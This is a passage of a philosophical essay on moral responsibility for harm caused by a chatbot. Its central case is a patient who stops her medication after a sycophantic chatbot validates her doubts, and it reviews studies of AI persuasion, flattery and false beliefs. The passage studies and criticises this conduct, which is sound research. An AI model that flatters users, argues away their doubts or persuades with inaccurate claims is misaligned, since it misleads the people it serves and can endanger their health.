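Nora's case differs from that of the assassins because no single contribution was enough to cause the stroke. Kiener thinks this may make each contributor more or less responsible, depending on what causation is. If causing something means passing on energy or force, an assassin whose bullet kills only in combination with another contributes less than one whose bullet would have killed by itself. If it means making a difference to whether something happens, the first assassin contributes more, since the victim would have lived if he had not fired. On either view, his degree of responsibility depends on what he did, not on how much blame others have already received.

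The companies' conduct can still reduce Nora's blame, but only by changing her own situation. The replies misled her about the risk, so she knew less and deserves less blame for stopping. Suppose investigators discover that the company that trained the model had also hidden a bad test result from the app company. This adds to the first company's fault, but it doesn't change what Nora knew or could have done, so it should not reduce her blame any further. It would reduce her blame if responsibility were a fixed total divided among everyone who contributed.

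Thompson observes that even after we have blamed every individual as far as we fairly can, a disaster may still seem far greater than all their mistakes put together. This suggests a responsibility gap only if the size of the faults ought to match the size of the harm. A nurse who briefly misreads a label can kill a patient, but we do not conclude that someone else must also be to blame just because her fault was small.

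Compensation does have a fixed total. If Nora's care costs £200,000, she should receive £200,000 once, so every pound one company pays reduces what the other owes. Negligence law divides such costs, and often reduces the payment if the injured person was also at fault. If a court deducts 30 per cent for Nora's carelessness, it has decided how to divide the cost, but it has not shown that the companies are only 70 per cent to blame. Explanations and apologies do not divide in this way, since the model's trainer still owes Nora an apology after the app company has given its own.

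### What each contributor answers for

Gardner writes that we are directly responsible for our own actions, and indirectly responsible for what other people do as a result. Nora is directly responsible for stopping her tablets. The companies are directly responsible for how they built and ran the chatbot, and indirectly responsible for her decision.

| Contributor | Part in what happened | What they should answer for |
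|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Rewarded agreeable answers and licensed the model | How it tested for sycophancy, and what it told the app company |
| App company | Added the memory and system prompt, and ran the app | Why it offered the model for personal advice, and whether it looked for harm |
| Designers | Set targets for return visits | Whether they asked what was bringing people back |
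| Clinic | Prescribed the tablets but did not follow up | How clearly it explained the danger of stopping, and whether it could have noticed the missed supply |
| Nora | Stopped the tablets and told nobody | Why she never asked her doctor or a pharmacist |

The designers and their employer can both be answerable for the same targets, since holding one responsible doesn't make the other less so. But a designer's responsibility depends on how much freedom she had. Floridi notes that a highly successful executive can challenge a boss or resign in protest more easily than a young employee can. A junior designer who raised concerns and was overruled has a much better defense than the manager who overruled her.

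The clinic is a harder case because it failed to act. Kiener sets aside the problems that omissions raise, while Gardner counts failing to prevent something as one way of contributing to it. If the clinic's software flagged that Nora had not collected her medicine and nobody looked, the clinic has a fault to explain. If the clinic had no way of knowing, it may owe her only a short account of what it does when patients stop collecting their medicine.

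Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, discuss chatbots and delusions, and also argue that responsibility cannot lie exclusively with designers or platforms. They want clinicians to learn to recognise when a chatbot is sustaining a patient's delusion. Nora has no delusions, but a clinic could take a similar interest in ordinary advice, for example by asking patients whether anything they have read or heard has made them reluctant to take their tablets.

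Nora has people to answer to as well. She suffered most of the harm herself, but if her son has to give up work to care for her, he can reasonably ask why she told nobody.

### Whether spreading responsibility makes people careless

Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, "no one is likely to do anything about it". Suppose a tester notices that a chatbot praises people for stopping their medication. If she thinks forty colleagues share responsibility for fixing this, she may assume one of them will report the problem.

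Floridi's reply depends on each of the forty contributors bearing full responsibility rather than a share of it. Adding more people then doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, and it gives more people a reason to call for caution. This works only if everyone knows the rule and knows that the others know it too.

The reply works well for three cyclists, because they can see one another and a police officer can stop them all together. In a large company, people's incentives also depend on how likely they are to have to answer for their part. If Nora can realistically question only five of a thousand contributors, each has on average a 1 in 200 chance of hearing from her, however responsible they are in theory.

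Floridi acknowledges a different problem, that the rule may make people too cautious. Careful people may avoid useful work or leave altogether, while reckless people rely on others to be careful. If the most worried engineers resign from the app company, their less worried colleagues are left to run the chatbot. Floridi suggests adjusting the incentives, for instance by holding people responsible in proportion to their ability to prevent the harm.

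Thompson's more practical solution is to appoint particular people to watch for flaws in how an organisation works and to recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame. This adds more contributors, but gives the new ones precise duties. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, and Thompson admits these requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it.

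They also need to be free of conflicting tasks. Before the Gulf oil spill, the American agency that regulated offshore drilling was also supposed to promote it. The government later split the agency up. By the same reasoning, the team that sets targets for return visits should not be the team that decides whether the chatbot flatters people too much.

Thompson's examples show that confused duties can contribute to disasters, but not that organisations with named overseers have fewer disasters. An overseer without real power could also become a convenient person to blame, like the operators in Elish's study. The app company would have to let its overseer delay a release, and its executives would remain answerable for any warning they ignored.

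## The view that the system itself can be responsible

The chatbot produced every reply that persuaded Nora, and the people who built it never saw those replies. This raises the question of whether the chatbot itself could be responsible for them. Porter and colleagues rule this out from the start, but several philosophers and computer scientists take the possibility seriously. They disagree mainly about what a thing must be able to do before we can hold it responsible.

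### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set the lowest requirements for moral agency. They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. They count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no free will, feelings or beliefs.

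Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two hospital carers through a security camera. Both monitor patients, make decisions and learn from past treatments. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the camera does not show which is which. They argue that if we can't tell the two apart, we should count both as moral agents.

This claim is weaker than it sounds. They call a machine "accountable" only in the sense that it is the source of some good or evil, and they accept that it would be ridiculous to blame a piece of software. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person. The dog is the source of something good, although the search is only a game to it. A small child can be accountable in the same sense. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives the example of a three-year-old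 who breaks a plate in a gift shop and is causally but not morally responsible for it.

On this account, the chatbot is a source of Nora's bad advice, and somebody should correct, disconnect or delete it. Floridi and Sanders suggest these measures as the machine equivalents of sanctions, but they don't regard re-engineering a machine as punishment. So their view can be true without identifying anyone Nora can blame.

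Their definition also makes agency depend on how much an observer can see. One of their examples is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game, and each bead for a possible move. The operator removes the beads for moves that led to a loss and adds beads for moves that led to a win. Someone who watches many games sees a player changing its strategy, while someone who looks inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. By their definition, the machine is an agent when it is described from its games alone, but not when the description includes the rule.

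Nora is like the person watching the games, while the company's engineers can look inside the boxes. The chatbot that misled her might therefore count as an agent from her point of view but not from that of the engineers, who could have corrected it, so calling it an agent is a poor reason to excuse them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method against Floridi and Sanders, and concludes that a system that can't modify its own table of rules is not a moral agent, so its designer is fully responsible. A chatbot whose parameters stay fixed until the company retrains it looks much like such a system.

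### The comparison with companies

Companies and states have no feelings of their own, yet we hold them responsible for what they do. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that they are real agents because we can't explain their behaviour without attributing goals and beliefs to them. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as pursuing profit. List thinks an AI system can be an agent in the same way, though it is made of electronics rather than people.

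In the ferry disaster, the courts might have avoided a responsibility gap by holding the company itself responsible. Perhaps we could close the gap in Nora's case by holding the chatbot responsible.

List warns that the existence of a gap does not show that something must fill it. If a hurricane causes great damage and hardly anyone is to blame, the hurricane does not become responsible. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it meets three conditions:

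- It can judge what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- It has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to assess its choices.
- It has enough control to choose between its options.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge its decisions with moral reasons and expect a reasoned reply. List uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents of this kind. In 2021, List thought that AI systems did not yet meet the conditions but could in principle.

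Chatbots have since become conversable in the everyday sense. Nora could have a sensible discussion with one about whether it is wrong to flatter a patient. But the first condition also requires an agent to act on its judgements. Her chatbot might agree that nobody should argue away a patient's doubts, and then argue them away in its next reply. A company that accepts a complaint can change its policy for every customer, but the chatbot cannot retrain itself, so any lasting change depends on the company.

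A critic might say that companies respond to reasons only because their members do. List replies that only the response of the company as a whole matters, however it comes about. His reply is convincing about the ability to discuss reasons but less convincing about sanctions. A fine affects a company's behaviour because it worries people who can change what the company does, and a chatbot has no such people inside it.

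List also compares AI designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. But a company has more control over its chatbot than parents have over a child. It can produce the chatbot's motives by scoring thousands of its answers, and restore an earlier version if the chatbot starts to flatter people. If someone had secretly installed a person's desires, that person would have a good excuse for acting on them, and we would blame whoever installed them. So even if the chatbot could understand moral reasons, the company's control over it would still be a reason to hold the company responsible first.

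### Personhood where it is useful

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) instead treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies give to things to solve practical problems. This approach avoids the question of what AI systems are really like. A society can split the bundle, for instance by making an AI system subject to sanctions without giving it a vote.

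Supporters of this view point out that the law already treats some things this way. A court can arrest a ship that has caused harm and sell it to pay the victims, which is useful when the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori people regard as an ancestor. Neither practice requires the ship or the river to be conscious.

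The approach works best for an AI system with no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no human to sue, but a court could seize its funds or software.

*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* distinguishes holding someone responsible because they deserve it from doing so because it is likely to have a good effect. Leibo and colleagues base their proposal on the second reason, so it does not require machines to deserve blame. Whether it is justified depends on whether it would help.

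Seizing Nora's chatbot the way a ship is arrested would do little for her. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and its owner wants it back. Her chatbot owns nothing, and she knows which company runs it, so seizing it would be a roundabout way of making that company pay. Leibo and colleagues themselves discuss companion AIs mainly as a case where treating a system as a person causes problems, because its design can exploit people's emotional attachment.

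They also require an AI person to have a stable identity, so that others know whom they are dealing with. That identity is unclear in Nora's case, because "the chatbot" could mean the language model, the app built on it, or the app together with its stored notes about her. If the company replaced the model after her stroke, a court might sanction a model that had never interacted with her.

### What blame requires

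Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022), in *Blame It on the AI?*, take a stricter view based on Aristotle. For someone to be morally responsible, the action must originate in them, and they must know the relevant circumstances, be free from compulsion, and decide after deliberating. Constantinescu and colleagues apply these conditions to artificial moral advisors, imagined apps that give people personalised moral advice. They conclude that such an app could not meet the conditions, and that people who follow its suggestions are fully responsible for the results. Good advice might even make people more responsible, because they would understand their situation better.

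The conclusion about users needs qualifying for Nora, who received bad advice. Aristotle excuses some people who act in ignorance, such as someone who gives a thirsty person a drink without knowing it is poisoned. Nora has a weaker excuse, because she could have asked a pharmacist, but some of her ignorance came from the advice itself. Even if she were fully responsible, this would not clear the company.

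Blame also seems to require a target that can care about what it did. Some philosophers argue that only a being with feelings can be a moral agent, because nobody can understand what is wrong with inflicting pain without knowing what pain is like. For a system that feels nothing, "avoid causing pain" would be just one more priority.

The comparison with companies challenges this argument, because a company does not feel pain either. But its staff do, and they can be horrified by what they have helped to do. A conscious AI system might care in this way, but List considers that possibility very hypothetical. A chatbot with neither feelings of its own nor members who have them could at most be an agent that we correct rather than blame.

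### Giving reasons and making amends

A chatbot comes closer to being answerable than to being accountable, because it can at least produce reasons if Nora asks why it kept mentioning her mother. But *Should Care Robots Answer?* argues that a morally adequate answer must be sincere and guided by moral standards. An explanation the chatbot makes up on the spot does not meet that requirement, however considerate it sounds.

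List describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a system's inputs and internal state, like the flight recorder on an aircraft. Investigators could use it to find out why the chatbot raised the subject of Nora's mother. These records would help the company to answer Nora, just as a flight recorder helps an airline and investigators to account for a crash, but they would not make the chatbot itself answerable to her.

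Holding the chatbot accountable is harder. It has no money to pay for Nora's care and no job to lose, and it can't guarantee that it will treat the next patient differently.

To avoid this problem, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take over responsibility for it. Assets or insurance would cover any compensation. If neither condition could realistically be met, the owners or operators could be strictly liable for the harm.

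*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring AI systems to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check their quality. It adds that transferring responsibility to a group fills a gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. The second objection is right about blame, since a company does not become blameworthy by signing a form, but it is weaker for compensation, because an insurer can pay for Nora's care without having done anything wrong.

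### Whom people blame

Members of the public are more willing than many philosophers to hold machines responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a short story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. The driver's AI assistant was either inactive or gave a warning, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story ended with a crash or a narrow escape. Each person read one version and rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, on a scale from −100 to 100.

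In the stories that ended in a crash, people rated an active assistant 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was active. The active assistant still scored 68 points lower than the driver. When there was no crash, the two scored about the same, so people gave the assistant credit more readily than blame. It made no difference whether the warning came by voice or vibration. Ratings of blame and causation followed a similar pattern, so people weren't just using "responsible" to mean "involved". Yet they tended to describe the assistant as a tool.

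Longin and colleagues then gave the crash story to 194 other people, with a warning device that did not use AI. They found no significant sign that the device shared responsibility with the driver. The driver's ratings still differed by 17 points, and the device's by 14, depending on whether the device was active. Because the sample was much smaller, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, so the difference between AI and simple tools may be smaller than it appears.

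That study asked only about the driver and the assistant, not the developer. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) included developers in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 815 people in the United States short scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. They did a similar ranking after reading articles about AI, some of which described it in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions.

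The human terms had little or no effect on people's views, but articles about the dangers of AI did change them, so a single reading session can have an effect. The weak effect of the human terms is therefore some evidence against the idea that describing AI in human terms leads people to blame it. However, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that such language might matter with repeated exposure, and reading a few articles is very different from confiding in a chatbot for three weeks.

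The ranking also limits what the study can show about responsibility. Someone who thinks the AI system has no responsibility still has to rank it, presumably last. Because the rules allow no ties, moving the system up the list means moving the user or the developer down. The method therefore treats responsibility as a fixed total, which Kiener rejects.

The study closest to Nora's situation is much smaller. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with a manipulative and a neutral version of the chatbot's reply. Some participants held companies and developers responsible for the manipulation, others blamed the model or the users, and many described responsibility as shared or unclear. The sample is too small to show how common each view is. Participants also often missed subtle tactics such as flattery, especially when they relied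 on the AI and doubted their own judgement. Someone like Nora might therefore never notice the manipulation, and so blame no one for it.

These findings do not settle who is actually responsible. If most people blamed a weather forecaster for a storm, the forecaster would still be innocent. The findings matter more if, as some philosophers believe, being responsible depends on our practices of holding one another responsible. But even on that view, our reactions have to be fitting. Assigning blame to a chatbot in a survey is also much less than having a practice of holding it responsible. A survey rating does not show that people would accept an apology from a chatbot, or that they would feel satisfied after blaming it.

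### Whether blaming the system shields the company

In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that AI is a tool built by people with interests of their own, and that humanising it makes it easier for those people to dodge responsibility. List is more open to the idea that machines can be responsible, but also worries that people will delegate risky decisions to AI and then escape blame by saying "the algorithm did it", a defence some lawmakers have already barred.

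Blaming the chatbot does not logically excuse the company, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. But people may judge as if there were. In the study of driving assistants, the driver's rating fell as the assistant's rose. A company might likewise receive less blame when people blame its chatbot, although none of the three studies tested this directly.

Some versions of the view shield companies from responsibility more than others. Floridi and Sanders recommend dealing directly with the artificial agent instead of looking for its creator, partly because so many people and programs contribute to modern software. Correcting the chatbot might protect the next patient, but it would not pay for Nora's care or tell her why the company released it. Her case calls for correction, compensation and an explanation. If contributors are hard to trace, that is a reason to demand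 better records from companies rather than to stop questioning them.

Legal personhood could give a company a stronger shield against liability. The company might register its chatbot as a separate person, give it £1,000 and tell Nora to claim against the chatbot. List's requirement of adequate assets or insurance would prevent this, and might get Nora compensated sooner than a long dispute about fault would. But the company would presumably fund the insurance, and a law could require that without making the chatbot a legal person. The case for personhood is stronger when there is no company to shield. If a system still earns money after its owner is gone, seizing its funds may be the only way to compensate the people it harms.

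## How much conversational systems change what people decide

Each view of Nora's case assumes something about how strongly the chatbot influenced her. If chatbots barely change what people do, she would probably have stopped taking her tablets anyway, and the company's failings would have had little to do with her stroke. It is harder to hold her alone responsible if chatbots have a large effect.

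Researchers have measured changes in people's beliefs, intentions and behaviour. Nora might come to believe that she doesn't need her tablets, then intend to stop taking them, and then stop. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental attitudes, points out that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour are not interchangeable. For example, many people believe they should exercise more, and even plan to, but don't do it.

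### Changed opinions

The largest experiments are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 UK adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model set up to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. In a typical version of the experiment, they moved about 9 points towards the position the model argued for, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

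Some participants read a persuasive 200-word message written by a model instead of having a conversation with one. Conversation changed opinions by 2.9 points more than the message with one model and 3.6 points more with another, making it 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive. This is the closest comparison in these experiments to Nora's leaflet and her chatbot, and it supports treating the two differently. But nine minutes of conversation can contain far more argument than 200 words, so a longer leaflet might narrow the gap.

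*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI systems replied almost instantly and at much greater length. When the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can write, not from any special insight into people.

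The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore has little effect after several months. This is less reassuring in Nora's case, because she talked to her chatbot most evenings and could act before its influence faded.

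The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends, or from a doctor to a patient, can be unusually effective. So a chatbot that is more persuasive than a champion debater might not be more persuasive than a doctor whom Nora had trusted for years.

### Facts, true and false

The 2025 experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after their initial training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

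Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against the view that Nora's chatbot was powerful because it knew so much about her, but the information was limited to things like age, politics and the person's initial view of the issue. It did not include a fear confided over several evenings. The result suggests that a profile doesn't make arguments much more convincing. Conversation still might, since even the models without the information could answer each participant's objections. A profile can also do harm by making models endorse more of a user's mistakes, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found.

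The more persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. An AI model that the researchers had checked against professional fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of all the factual claims accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts. The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because models instructed to produce many claims produce more bad ones.

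Participants in the 2026 study were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. It would have been ordinary for Nora to miss false claims during the conversation.

Persuasion can also correct errors. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Such a system could presumably help a patient understand why she needs her tablets.

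It is less clear how carefully people weigh the reasons a chatbot gives. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that moral advice from ChatGPT swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations with reasons had about as much influence as social pressure from other people, while unexplained ones had less. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly. If the later results hold up, people do assess a chatbot's reasons to some extent, but a chatbot can still persuade them with bad reasons that sound good.

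### Encouragement and intentions

Nora's chatbot also praised her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such praise in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then asked 800 people in the United States to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

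On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received affirmation.

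In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and told others that an AI system had. Participants trusted the supposed AI system less, but it influenced them just as much. So a friend who flattered Nora in the same words might have had the same effect. On this evidence, chatbots differ from people mainly in that they flatter more often and are always available.

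The study had no neutral group, so some of the difference may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people humbler. This matters little for judging the company, because it should have offered Nora a franker chatbot. It matters more for judging whether she would have been better off with no chatbot. The study also measured what people intended to do about their real conflicts, not whether they later apologised.

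People who had received affirmation also rated themselves about 13 per cent more likely to return with similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one rather than a neutral one or one that challenged them. The same paper reports that people who used a sycophantic chatbot over time became less satisfied with their real social interactions. Both findings suggest why someone like Nora might keep taking her doubts to the chatbot instead of to another person.

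### Acting on advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 UK adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had these discussions said they had followed its advice.

That figure should be compared with the result for a second group, who talked to the chatbot about hobbies. In that group, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed its advice. The difference is 16 points, but the two groups received different kinds of advice. Some people in both groups may already have been planning to do what the chatbot advised. The study had no group that received advice from a person or a leaflet, and it relied on participants' own reports of what they had done.

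Participants followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. Even when the recommended action would be hard to reverse or have large consequences, more than 60 per cent said they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people do not become more cautious as the stakes rise. But their software blocked potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so most were following reasonable advice, and the study does not show that they would have followed dangerous advice as readily.

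The best evidence on directly observed behaviour comes from petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 UK adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about something neutral.

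The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign. In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mainly among existing supporters.

This second pattern fits Nora, who already wanted to be off the tablets and may have needed a push more than an argument. A defender of the user view can say that the wish was hers from the start. A critic of the company can reply that the wish would not have given her a stroke if she had never acted on it. Both are right, and the petition study suggests that chatbots are good at getting people to act on wishes they already have. But giving up a prescribed medicine is a much bigger step than signing a petition.

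In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares a chatbot with a search page, much like versions three and two of Nora's case. When the chatbot only listed sponsored products first, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, which was not significantly different from the search page. When it actively promoted them, 55.5 per cent did, even with a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. The chat format alone therefore made little difference. The increase came from active promotion, and whoever trains and instructs the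 system controls whether it does that.

### Weeks of conversation

Most of these experiments involved a single conversation, whereas Nora's lasted three weeks. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user, and others had neither. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show how people's views would have changed without one.

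Before the main study, the researchers ran a two-day trial with 119 people and noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional. They changed its instructions to prevent this. Since such a short, small trial can reveal this kind of problem, it is reasonable to expect companies to look for it.

Longer studies have measured well-being rather than decisions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a month with a chatbot designed to seek a relationship had no discernible average effect on emotional or social health. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

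*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 28-day trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, among 981 participants, those who used it longer were lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how long to use it beyond the five minutes, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

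### What happens in real conversations

Experiments can isolate causes but may not resemble ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Several members of the research team work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for signs of what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values.

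To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions. The ratings measure what a conversation could lead to, because researchers usually can't see what the user did next.

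A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. That is rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. About 5 per cent of conversations about health carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. False beliefs most often came from a chatbot validating what the user already thought, rather than inventing something new. Users typically sought this validation, built on it, and seldom tested what they were told.

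Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they had done something that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people may never return to report what happened. They also studied each conversation separately, so if Nora opened a new chat each evening, no single one would show three weeks of answered doubts. Unless she mentioned stopping her tablets, the count would also miss her decision.

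Errors by the rating model could make the figures too high or too low. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. When the true rate is around 1 in 1,300, wrongly flagging 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 would more than double the total. The figures are therefore more useful for showing that a problem exists, and where it is concentrated, than exactly how common it is. They also don't measure how often friends or websites do the same thing.

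In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received more approval than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, which suggests that the users had not noticed the beliefs were false. Conversations with signs that users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values received less approval, presumably because many of those users regretted what they did. A company that relies on ratings may therefore learn about harm only when users recognise it.

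People bring medical decisions to these systems. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* cites Anthropic figures showing that health and wellness made up 27 per cent of requests for personal guidance. Some users asked about medication doses, and some said they could not afford professional help. Nora had a doctor she could ring, but the criticism that someone should have asked a professional is weaker when they don't have one to ask.

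### Why averages can hide serious harm

A small average effect can mean that everyone changes slightly or that a few people change a lot. Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of 1 user in 200 by 40 points on a 100-point scale and doesn't affect the rest. In a trial with 1,000 users, five would be badly affected, but the group's average would fall by only 0.2 points, which ordinary differences between people would easily hide.

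Besides measuring average effects, Luettgau and colleagues counted the people whose symptoms of anxiety or depression became markedly worse. Symptoms worsened this much for about 6 to 8 per cent of people in every group, including the one that discussed hobbies. This is some evidence against widespread harm from a single conversation, but the study was too small to rule out serious harm to 1 person in 200. The researchers also used a general sample of adults and filtered the chatbot's replies, so the study provides little evidence about how an ordinary chatbot affects someone in crisis who uses it for months.

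Most of the evidence about such users comes from cases and correlations. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper about delusions associated with AI, suggests that feeling understood and validated can make a person less able to question a belief, whatever the belief is. It cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. The endorsement may have kept people talking, or people with stronger delusions may have talked longer and drawn more endorsement.

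Nora is not in this group, but the company serves people who are. A low average risk would be a poor defence if the company knew that a few users were in serious danger.

### Whether Nora would have stopped anyway

A complete record of Nora's conversations could show that she raised a doubt on Tuesday, that the chatbot argued against it, and that she decided to stop on Wednesday. But it could not show what she would have done without those conversations, because she might have stopped on Wednesday anyway after reading the leaflet.

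Suppose 100 people like Nora read the leaflet and 30 of them stop taking their tablets. Another 100 talk to the chatbot and 50 stop. If the chatbot never persuades anyone to keep taking tablets they would otherwise have given up, it made the difference for 20 of those 50 people, and the other 30 would have stopped anyway. All 50 transcripts might look much the same, so we could say there was a 40 per cent chance that the chatbot made the difference for Nora, but not whether it did.

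Courts have their own rules for deciding what caused an injury. For moral purposes, the uncertainty weakens the claim that the company caused Nora's stroke, but not the claim that it was careless or disloyal in how it trained the chatbot.

### What the evidence gives each view

People's active part in these conversations supports the user view. Users often ask for the validation they receive, and persuasion to act seems to work best on those who are already sympathetic. None of these experiments shows a chatbot leading ordinary adults to do something dangerous that they had no inclination to do. On this evidence, Nora's own wish to stop probably explains a good part of her decision.

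The evidence suggests that users can't be relied on to protect themselves. People struggled to notice false claims, labels barely reduced the influence of sales talk, and knowing that a reply came from an AI did not make flattery less effective. Nora could have protected herself by asking someone else, but probably not by reading the replies more carefully.

The evidence gives more support to the company view, particularly on what a developer can foresee and control. Developers control the models' training and instructions, which changed the models' influence far more than personal information about users did. They can also measure these effects before release, as these researchers did. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it. This is good evidence that a company can make harm like Nora's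 more or less likely, but it can't establish that the company caused hers.

### An experiment that would settle more

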